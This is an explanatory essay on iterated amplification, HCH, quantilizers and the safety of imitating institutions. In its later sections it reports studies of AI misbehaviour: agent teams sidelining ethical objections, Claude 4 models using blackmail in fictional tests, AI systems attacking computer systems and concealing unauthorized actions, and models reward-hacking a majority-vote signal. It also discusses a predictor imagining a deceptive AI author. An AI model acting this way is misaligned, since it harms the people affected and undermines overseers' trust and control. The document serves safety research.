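A model that imitates published records can learn only from what institutions have done and chosen to publish. Its developers could instead have copies of the model work together like an institution, and train the next version on what the group produces. That would still be imitation, but the group being imitated would improve along with the model. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated amplification.

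### The training loop

In one example, a person has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. She splits the question into parts, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, and gives each part to a copy of the model. She then combines the copies' answers, using her own judgment to weigh costs against benefits.

An untrained model's answers are useless, so at first she can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those answers. Its copies can then handle the easy parts of harder questions, which lets her answer those too, and her new answers become the next training data. Amplification is the step in which the person and the copies do better together than one copy could. Distillation is the step in which a new model learns to give the team's answers directly, without the team. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*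 writes a full round as:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds.

No person could answer millions of questions this way, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. This model takes her place for most of the training. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on what the person asks and how she uses the replies, since nothing in the process scores the results.

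The experiments covered five small computing problems. In one, a fixed shuffle repeatedly rearranges 64 items, and the model has to work out where an item will be after, for example, 60 shuffles. It can split that question in two, first finding where the item will be after 30 shuffles and then where an item in that position will be after 30 more. The model learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

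In these experiments, a hand-written program split the problems. The experiments show that the loop can work when a good way of dividing the problem is known, but not that people can divide the questions they most want answered. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that in many important uses, developers would turn the team's judgments into a reward and train the model to maximize it. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument would not cover a model trained this way.

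### Humans consulting humans

With perfect training, the loop would approach an ideal that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if she had the same machine. She is in effect consulting copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree.

Each person in the tree has to ask for something easier than what she was asked, because passing the question on unchanged makes no progress. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture might see that she could do it with three smaller results. She asks for those, and the copies who receive those requests ask for smaller results still, until each piece is short enough for one person to prove in a sitting.

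People can only guess how much such a tree could do. One participant in an online discussion of HCH guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which everyone has a day and can ask ten questions, could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity. The participant added that most people were less optimistic. This ten-level tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, but nobody in it would have studied the subject for longer than a day.

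HCH is human-anchored in the sense that a person would plausibly take every step in the tree, even though no person would produce the whole tree. The models that answered questions about a film writer's award one step at a time had a similar relation to their sources. But the definition of HCH allows more than one outcome if answering a question can involve asking the same question again. One of Christiano's readers imagined an answer so persuasive that everyone who consults the machine repeats it. By giving that answer, the machine would correctly imitate the person it is meant to imitate, and the definition doesn't rule this out.

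### Does safety survive every round?

The argument that the scheme is safe works by induction, starting with a safe person. If a safe person and safe copies always make a safe team, and a model that learns to reproduce a safe team is always safe, then every later model is safe, however capable it becomes. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, presents this as a hope rather than a result.

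In this kind of induction, small risks at each step compound. Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning has an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful deviation. The chance that 100 steps all avoid a harmful deviation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Christiano recognized this problem in 2016 and proposed that several copies answer each question, discuss their answers and vote. If three copies each fail 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, at least two fail together about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance of completing a 100-step chain without an error rises to 97 percent.

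Voting also has to remove errors at least as fast as amplification adds them. Suppose that the person relies on ten copies, and that one harmful answer among the ten is enough to make hers harmful. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, her team fails almost 10 percent of the time. A majority vote among three such teams fails 2.6 percent of the time, which is worse than a single copy. If the next model fails as often as that vote, another round raises the rate to 13 percent. With copies that fail 0.1 percent of the time, the same procedure lowers the rate to 0.03 percent and then to 0.003 percent. Repeated rounds make the system safer if the initial failure rate is below roughly 1 in 300, and less safe if it is higher. Distillation also introduces errors, so in practice the threshold would be lower.

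All of this assumes that copies fail independently. If every copy gets the same one step in a thousand wrong, no amount of voting can raise the chance of an error-free 100-step chain above about 90 percent, or of an error-free 1,000-step chain above about 37 percent. Christiano treats making such questions extremely hard to find as a separate problem. He also notes that voting requires copies of roughly equal ability, since one unusually capable and malicious copy could persuade the others to accept a bad answer.

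### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticized the scheme in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person, and considered this the most interesting part of the idea, but he doubted that a large group of such imitations would also be safe.

He compared the group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which an English speaker follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it and can't use it to order the food she likes. Similarly, good people who each handle a small piece of a problem may run a process that none of them understands, so their good intentions can't guide it. As a test, he imagined workers who each live for one day, start with only arithmetic, and can learn algebra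 by evening. He asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus, unless they were blindly operating some larger intelligence.

Christiano answered that a system becomes misaligned when something in it searches hard for whatever scores well. He wanted to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without adding that kind of search. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a dangerous search without realizing it, and that the scheme would then have failed. He thought the real disagreement was whether difficult thinking can be split up, and that experiments could settle it.

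Yudkowsky also argued that good imitation is harder than good performance. A program whose moves could pass for those of Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is harder to build than one that beats him. A model that imitates people accurately enough for the scheme might therefore be more capable than they are, and dangerous before anyone had a way to make it safe. A rougher imitation would be easier to build but would lose the guarantee. If the only test is whether people can tell the copy from the original, the copy may have any flaw they can't detect.

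Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't depend on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer examine the model's reasoning, and to look for the situations where the model would behave worst. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would largely give up on the approach. His scheme therefore needs more than imitation to be safe, so Cohen and Hutter's argument can't simply be applied to it.

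*Prize for probable problems* reports the results of a 2018 contest for criticisms of the scheme, including a $5,000 award for a post by Wei Dai and the discussion around it. The post and discussion were about how hard it is to learn corrigibility, a willingness to be corrected, in small pieces. This might be hard because someone who reads two sentences of a conversation usually can't tell whether the whole conversation is manipulative.

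### Can hard work be split up?

The first experiments of the kind Christiano hoped for used people. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one from late 2018, in which each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new to the problem. The groups solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending all ten minutes reading it. That participant made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organizers concluded little because they couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

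Ought (2020), a research organization that studied how to split up reasoning, ran a more controlled test. An expert read a whole film review and made a true or false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step likely.

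With the most detailed arguments, this procedure was right about 34 of 49 claims, or 69 percent. It was right 65 percent of the time with less detailed arguments and 55 percent with none. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy with the most detailed arguments was 59 percent. Calling every claim false would have been right 51 percent of the time.

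Ought's examples of failure are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning these as comments on their maturity. A judge who read the whole review would easily have seen that they were adults, but the facts that showed this were scattered through it, and no short quotation made it clear.

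OpenAI found a similar weakness in 2021, when it trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model summarized short sections, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. It learned by imitating people's summaries and from rewards based on people's preferences. People who had read the books rated the results out of seven. About 5 percent of the model's summaries earned a six, the typical score for summaries written by people, and 15 percent earned a five. The summaries included important events, but often missed important details or the broader context.

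Current models can do much more within each piece, and dividing the work now succeeds on some large tasks. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and co-authors had small language models solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call proposed a single move, and repeated calls voted on which move to make. The system finished without a mistake, which shows that voting can control errors over very long sequences of steps. But Meyerson's team supplied the strategy for the puzzle, and each move had one right answer that depended only on the current position.

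Teams of agents get mixed results on less conveniently structured work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants outperformed a single agent by 90 percent on its internal test of research questions, though such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Later that year, Yubin Kim and co-authors compared 180 arrangements of agents. A central coordinator with assistants improved results by 81 percent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

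So both sides of the 2018 exchange were partly right. Some difficult work can be split among agents that each see only part of it, and the benefits can be large. The clearest failures occur when the meaning of each part depends on the rest. Developing a new scientific theory is probably closer to that kind of work than to solving the Tower of Hanoi.

### Teaching people what the model knows

Splitting up a question also doesn't help if the copies know things that the person can't evaluate. A variant called imitative generalization is meant to put the model's knowledge into a form that people can judge. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which is based on work with Christiano, uses photographs of dogs as an example.

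Suppose that every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing on snow. A network might learn that a white lower half means "husky", and then fail on huskies in grass. In imitative generalization, a computer instead searches for written instructions that people could use to label the photographs. It chooses the instructions z with the highest value of:

log(how plausible people find z) + log(how probable people would find the known labels, given z)

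"Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white at the bottom" explain the labeled photographs equally well, but people find the first much more plausible. People then use that description to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate these labels, so no model has to apply what it has learned to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

The formula also lets people learn things they would not have expected. Suppose they consider a strange rule a million times less plausible than a familiar one, but the strange rule makes each correct label twice as probable. After 20 photographs, the evidence outweighs their doubts. The result should approximate what people would conclude if they could study all the data the model has seen. This is a more ambitious target than any existing institution's output, and people still make each judgment that goes into it.

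The method is still a research proposal. Searching through all possible instructions is very hard, and the best ones might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification to consult them. Some knowledge may not fit into words. The instructions could include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but the notes might be wrong. For example, a note could call a snow detector a husky detector and still fit the labeled photographs perfectly. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that the network ignores ears and fur.

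### Why copies make a poor crowd

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in the randomness of sampling. A vote among them removes occasional mistakes, much as a low temperature does, but keeps any mistake the model usually makes. Adding copies soon stops helping, as it does in any group whose errors are correlated.

Models from different companies share much of their training text and many of their methods, which limits their independence. In 2025, Elliot Kim and co-authors compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and co-authors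 found the same trend that year, and also found that models acting as judges favored answers from models similar to themselves.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, since good models would all be marked wrong on those questions. Otherwise, the trend is a problem for iterated amplification, which needs error correction to become more effective as models improve, because better models' checks on one another seem to be less independent.

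Developers can nevertheless gain a lot by training a model on its own majority votes. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and co-authors at Google tried this with PaLM, a large language model, on school word problems. A single answer was right 56.5 percent of the time, and the most common of many answers was right 74.4 percent of the time. They then trained the model to imitate the reasoning that had led to the most common answers, without checking whether those answers were correct. Afterward, a single answer was right 73.5 percent of the time, and the most common answer 82.1 percent. The first vote was amplification, the training was distillation, and the second vote was another amplification, with voting in place of the person.

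The gains run out because each round removes the disagreement that made the vote useful. The large jury that faced a mix of ordinary and misleading questions was right 80 percent of the time, while each member was right 60 percent. A model that started out like one of those members and learned perfectly from the votes would also reach 80 percent. Its copies would then all give the same answers, so another vote would change nothing. The model would also be certain of its wrong answers to the misleading questions, which it used to get right one time in five.

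Real models can do better than this example because what they learn from one question helps with others. Yuxin Zuo and co-authors (2025) rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer on competition mathematics, and its score rose from 13 to 40 percent. But the reward measures whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. When Sheikh Shafayat and co-authors (2025) ran this kind of training for longer, performance rose and then collapsed. The models had learned to give the same answer to every question, which earned the reward because it always matched the majority.

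### Do groups of agents behave worse?

Christiano and colleagues expected copies to be easier to organize than people. Developers train every copy only to solve the problem it receives, so there are no careers, politics or conflicting interests to manage. One critic of HCH replied that a group can go wrong even if everyone in it means well. In a large tree, the messages that reach the top are the ones people are most inclined to pass on, which may be persuasive rather than true.

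*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organizations of agents that ran on the same model, using 12 business tasks. Ten tasks were to write a consulting proposal on a problem that real companies had tried to solve in ways that US regulators alleged were illegal. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, which the lender Countrywide had been accused of doing through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software. A news recommender could get more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system could save money by leaving possible cases of sepsis untreated.

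With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than the single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues measured by how well the proposals followed Claude's constitution. The single agent led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale. It refused more often, and refusals scored well, but it still led by 2.27 points without them. An AI model did the scoring, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72.

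The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, and an agent assigned to search the web or project revenue rarely considered whether the plan was ethical. A single agent handling the whole plan always considered this. Some agents in the consulting groups did object by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so their objections never reached the final proposal. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though its own program was more balanced. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. The agents had no conflicting interests, yet the group still filtered out ethical concerns, much as the critic of HCH had predicted.

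Shen and colleagues tried 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and the gap did not depend strongly on the design.

Changing the model mattered far more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the organizations' disadvantage on ethics, measured from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, both the single agent and the organization behaved better, but the gap between them stayed at 0.142. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

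These are older models, and Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that ethics and profit would conflict. The results show that copies of a safe model can form a team that is less safe than the model alone, though not that groups of agents usually behave worse. The induction therefore can't simply assume that copies of a safe model will form a safe team. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that better training can sometimes make this assumption true, so developers would have to test it for every new model and every kind of task.

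They would also have to test it before each distillation. The consulting organizations' proposals were more useful to the client than the single agent's, so a developer looking for better training data would have good reason to choose them. A model that learned to imitate them would write such proposals on its own, with no ignored emails to show that some agents had objected.

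## Does the safety argument survive when the demonstrator is an institution?

Cohen and Hutter base their safety argument on what individual people have done and what they would accept. Institutions do things that no individual does, so the argument may not carry over to a learner that imitates them. We can measure how much of it does by asking how much more probable a harmful output can become than it was among individuals. Exact imitation of a pool of separate writers makes a harmful output no more probable than it was for the writer most likely to produce it, because the learner only averages their probabilities. Selection, low temperature and joint writing can each raise the probability above that level. We can derive a limit on each increase with simple arithmetic, although only the limit for selection corresponds to a published theorem.

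### Selection

Suppose a journal accepts a share Z of its submissions. If some output makes up a share P of the submissions, and the journal accepts it with probability a, then:

share of published papers = P × a / Z

Since a can't exceed 1, no output can be more than 1/Z times as common in the journal as among its submissions. At a journal that accepts 5 percent, the limit is 20. If a developer trains only on papers that have passed three filters that each accept 5 percent, perhaps a journal, a prize committee and the developer's own quality check, the limit is 20³, or 8,000. Suppose one submission in a million contains dangerous instructions. At most one paper in 50,000 will contain them after one filter, and at most one in 125 after three.

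These are worst cases, in which the editors accept every dangerous paper. The limit doesn't depend on the editors' judgment, so even careless or corrupt editors can't exceed it. Ordinary selection stays well below the limit. The imaginary forum editor published 66 of every 100 replies, which gives a limit of about 1.5, and right answers became about 1.4 times as common.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same arithmetic to design safer AI agents. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may find a harmful one that its designers never considered. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the actions people might take by score and picks at random from the top few percent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the people's original behavior, and picking from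 the top 1 percent at most 100 times. A journal that publishes the 5 percent of submissions its referees rate highest is a quantilizer, and so is a learner that imitates the journal exactly.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the limit on expected harm holds only if there is also a limit on how much good the scores can overlook. Otherwise, overlooked benefits can cancel out overlooked harms in the average. Suppose one submission in 100 would prevent a disaster, another would cause an equally large one, and the referees notice neither effect. The submissions do no harm on average. But if the journal accepts five in 100, and happens to reject all the papers that prevent disasters and accept all those that cause them, a fifth of its papers will cause a disaster. Carey proves that when overlooked benefits and harms can both be unlimited,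 only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the scores exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than these agents by the designer's real standard. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only at controlling a hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1 percent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks.

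The limit also applies only to what the editors judge as a unit. If a harmful plan is spread over ten papers and the journal judges each one separately, selection could make the whole plan about ten trillion (20¹⁰) times as probable. MIRI similarly notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The argument so far assumes that submissions stay fixed, but real authors learn what referees like. Suppose one draft in 1,000 overstates its conclusions, and referees prefer such drafts. Selection alone can multiply their share by at most 20, to 2 percent. Once authors notice the preference, half of all drafts may overstate their conclusions. The limit is then 20 times one half, which is more than 100 percent and so rules out nothing. The published record would shift even if authors only copied the papers they read, because the journal would select again from each new generation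 of drafts. After five generations, selection could multiply the share found in the first authors' drafts by up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

### Low temperature

A learner that imitates unreviewed work needs a low temperature to remove scattered errors, and lowering the temperature weakens the limit far more than selection does. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses. For each clause, half of all lawyers write a version that favors the seller, and the rest divide equally between two fairer versions. If lawyers choose each clause independently, the probability that all 100 favor the seller is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 10³⁰. Probably no lawyer has ever written such a contract, but a learner near temperature 0 writes it every time. An editor would have to reject all but one draft in 10³⁰ to have the same effect.

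The problem remains at a milder temperature of 0.5, where each clause favors the seller with probability two thirds and the one-sided contract is still about three trillion times as probable as it was among lawyers. Real lawyers may balance a harsh clause with a generous one, and a good learner would imitate that too, but nothing guarantees that lawyers do this.

At a single step, low temperature can be safer than exact imitation. If an office sends one payment in 300 to the wrong account, a learner near temperature 0 never makes that mistake. But if 55 percent of engineers' reports leave out a safety warning, the learner leaves it out of every report. Among ten engineers working independently, at least one would include the warning about 399 times in 400. Abreu and colleagues note that nonexperts often share misconceptions, so we should expect many faults of this sort.

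Developers have a safety reason to prefer institutional records. If editors have already removed most errors, the learner can do well at temperature 1. Editors also select whole papers, while sampling at low temperature in effect selects again at every word.

### Joint production

When people write together, the probability that each would write something alone no longer limits the probability that they write it together. Suppose a hospital analyst is willing to calculate how much the hospital would save by delaying a treatment but would never recommend the delay, while a manager will recommend whichever option is cheapest but would never do the calculation. Together they produce a memo recommending the delay. Neither would write it alone, so a limit set at any multiple of either person's probability would be zero, even though the pair does write the memo. The only limit left is how often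 the hospital writes such memos, since an exact imitator writes them equally often.

Whether that is reassuring depends on whether institutions behave better or worse than their members. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a well-organized group can be an agent, and that we can't infer its judgment on a question from its members' views on that question alone. The court in the contract case could find the defendant liable even though most of its judges disagreed. A board of directors could likewise accept each premise of an argument for a harmful plan, and so commit itself to the plan even though most directors reject it. Its procedures could also commit it to refusing something that most directors want.

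People in groups may also leave a problem for someone else. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were also listening. If five people each act independently with a probability of 31 percent, at least one acts 84 percent of the time, so the four extra people add no safety.

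The effect does not appear everywhere. Richard Philpot and co-authors later studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts. A bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. Those bystanders could see the danger and one another, which people in separate departments often can't.

Dividing a task can weaken people's scruples too. In a standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock. When someone else operated the switch and the participants only helped, 37 of 40 continued to the end. In another version, two fellow helpers played by actors refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. An institution may therefore be more or less ethical than its members, depending partly on whether they see anyone object. The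 teams of Claude agents in which colleagues ignored emailed objections had a similar weakness.

Serious harm can also come from an organization that follows its own rules. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers had repeatedly judged seal damage on earlier flights acceptable, and that each decision made the next one easier. She called this the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers argued against it, but their managers sent NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead. A learner trained on the flight reviews from those years would have learned to write reasonable-sounding approvals.

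Cohen and Hutter's argument still offers some assurance against extinction. No institution has controlled all of humanity, and hardly any would choose to end it. But an institution can create a risk that none of its members would have chosen, because each handles only a part that seems acceptable. Institutions also have safeguards that their output doesn't include, such as employees who can resign, warn the public or testify in court. An imitator can reproduce the influence these people had on past decisions. In a new situation, it can only guess what they would do, and there may be no employees left who could act.

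### Missing signs of human limits

Krueger worried that a learner would mistake limited human planning for unlimited planning. Cohen and Hutter answered that the data would show people's limits. Suppose a record of 1,000 steps includes 100 obviously wasteful ones, and a learner considers two explanations: a person who wastes 10 percent of steps, and a nearly perfect planner who wastes 0.1 percent. The record is about 10¹⁵⁹ times as likely if the person produced it. But editing removes much of this evidence.

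Now suppose an editor deletes 99 of the wasteful steps. The remaining record fits the planner and a person plus an editor almost equally well. The learner's choice then depends on which explanation is simpler, and that may well be the planner.

This planner is efficient, but it does not seize control of the world before starting work. Published work contains plenty of evidence against such extreme planning, including small budgets, modest samples and lists of limitations. Most large datasets also include unedited writing that shows how people actually work. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest for a model trained only on polished plans.

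Institutions can sometimes assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, which Cohen and Hutter thought unattainable. For example, computer databases list perfect chess moves for every position with up to seven pieces. A learner could infer perfect planning from these moves, but the simplest explanation of them involves only the board.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* adds in a clarifying note that the demonstrator need not be human, as long as its decisions look like the result of planning over a long horizon. Some institutions fit this description better than people do. A pension fund or a forestry agency may plan for decades beyond its employees' careers, so its records contain less evidence of one of the limits Krueger feared a learner would miss.

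### Asking for better work than any institution's

Users may want better work than the institution has ever produced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains why asking a predictor for such work could be dangerous. A predictor continues a text as its likely author would. In 1990, the most likely author of an exceptionally strong chess game was a great human player, but by 2022 it was a computer. The better the work a prompt asks for, the stronger the predictor's evidence that an AI wrote it.

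Suppose that AI wrote one document in 1,000, that one AI document in 100 reaches the requested quality, and that only one document in a million by an individual person does. Then AI wrote about 91 percent of the documents that good. If the prompt specifies an institution where one human-written paper in 1,000 is that good, AI's share falls to about 1 percent. Imitating institutions therefore lets users ask for better work before the predictor starts predicting what an AI would write. It doesn't help once they ask for something no human institution would plausibly produce. Since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a request for a proof of another famous conjecture is more like the chess game of 2022 than the one of 1990.

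*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an early example of a model attributing its text to an AI. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and, at the end, credited it to "an AI writer". When the author's name came at the beginning of the article instead, the model gave a human name. The model had further training after pretraining, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

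The imagined author could be an AI that wants to deceive people. This would matter even if the model weren't superintelligent and had never seen real examples of such an AI. We shouldn't listen even to a person who is doing their best to advise us as a malicious superintelligence would.

Selection can make this problem worse. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers a user who has a model write many drafts and keeps the best. The more drafts the model writes, the greater the chance that the best one comes from the model playing a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. If one draft in 100,000 came from such a character, a filter that kept one draft in 8,000 could raise the character's share of the kept drafts to 8 percent. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score, not safer than the model that supplies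 the drafts, and worried less about filtering than about a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses several remedies and finds problems with each. A computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't check most other kinds of work this way. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, which makes it more likely that people did the work. But if the disaster is less probable than a hidden superintelligence that faked the evidence for it, the model should predict the superintelligence. Training only on older text makes an AI author less likely but leaves out much of what people have learned since.

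Another remedy is to divide a task into parts that people could plausibly finish in a short time, much as an institution divides its work, and have the model predict their work on each part separately. But feeding each answer into the next prompt can bring the problem back, because a long series of unlikely successes is a sign that something other than people produced it.

### Do documents about conduct change conduct?

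If a model predicts what an AI author would write, the danger depends on how it predicts AIs behave, which it learns partly from text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

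Anthropic found something similar after Claude 4 models used blackmail in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the models' safety training had not covered such situations well, so they relied on what they had learned in pretraining. The models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. This is evidence that a model's behavior depends on which character it takes itself to be playing.

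Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the improvement from constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

They also compared examples of good behavior with examples that explained the reasons for it. Training on about 10,000 test-like cases in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement. Those conversations also improved the results of a broader audit, whereas training on test-like cases carried over poorly to other situations.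 This suggests that a court's reasoned rulings might teach a model more about good conduct than a list of its verdicts would, though the researchers didn't test that.

Models trained on the same examples can also learn different values, depending on their earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values because their documents differed. A developer can't predict a model's values from an institution's decisions alone, because the model's other training data may affect what it learns from them.

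Anthropic's later experience is a reason for caution about all these results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch such behavior.

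The documents in these experiments mostly described how an AI should or might behave, while most institutional records describe how people behaved. To test whether those records have a similar effect, researchers could train one model on safety reviews from before the *Challenger* accident and another on the investigations that followed, then ask both whether to approve a different risky launch.

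## Can a system be pushed past human skill and held near human behavior?

Imitation tends to limit a system's skill, while training on rewards can lead it to do things that no person would. Developers often combine the two by training a model to imitate people, then improving it by search or reward while penalizing it for departing from what it imitated. They hope the search or reward will add skill and the penalty will keep the behavior human.

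### A reward and a penalty

The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the model's new behavior and the imitated behavior. Training maximizes:

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the imitated behavior

The weight λ is the price of departing from human behavior. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by finding where small changes in the probabilities stop improving this total. There, the logarithm of an action's new probability equals the logarithm of its human probability, plus its reward divided by λ, plus a constant that is the same for every action. Undoing the logarithms gives:

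new probability = human probability × e^(reward/λ) / C

C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a belief update, with the imitated behavior as the starting point and the reward as the evidence.

Byrnes's Pac-Man player, which learned from people who were kind to the ghosts, shows how much the weight matters. Suppose those people ate a ghost once in every 1,000 chances, and the player earns a reward of 1 for eating a ghost and 0 for sparing it. With a weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of eating a ghost by e, or about 2.7, so the player eats it 0.27 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the player eats it 96 percent of the time.

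If rewards range from 0 to 1, these multipliers also limit how much more probable any action can become. At a weight of 0.1, an action can become at most about 22,000 times more probable, the same limit as for a journal that publishes one submission in 22,000. An action with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Low temperature is a special case of the same formula, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its human probability. A weight of 1 then gives a temperature of 0.5.

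### Stronger play that still looks human

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested the idea in chess and Go. They started with networks that imitate human players, including Maia. They found that Maia's strongest version was clearly weaker than the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in the fastest games. They then added a search through continuations. The search favors moves that have led to good positions, and adds a bonus for moves to which the imitation network assigns high probability. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search explores that move more. Other researchers had shown that this kind of search approximately maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, though with the divergence measured in the opposite direction.

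The table shows how often each system's first choice matched the move a person played. "Best search" uses the most accurate setting tested, and "least human search" uses the smallest bonus for likely moves.

| Imitator | Alone | Best search | Least human search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, 1100-rated players | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, 1500-rated players | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, 1900-rated players | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
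| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Moderate search therefore made the systems much stronger and their play slightly more human. With some settings, they won more than 90 percent of games against the imitator alone and still predicted human moves better than it did. Accuracy improved most for the strongest chess players, probably because they plan further ahead and a network that doesn't search can't fully copy their planning. But Jacob and colleagues didn't test these systems against people, so the results show an imitator getting closer to the skill of the people it learned from, not exceeding it.

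Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for territory, and everyone moves at once. Players need allies to do well, but in the "no-press" version they can't send messages and must cooperate through their moves alone. With a penalty weight of 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' search predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it was stronger than search without a penalty and better at predicting people. In games among eight programs, it averaged 32.9 percent of the points, compared with 31.3 percent for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9 percent for the imitator.

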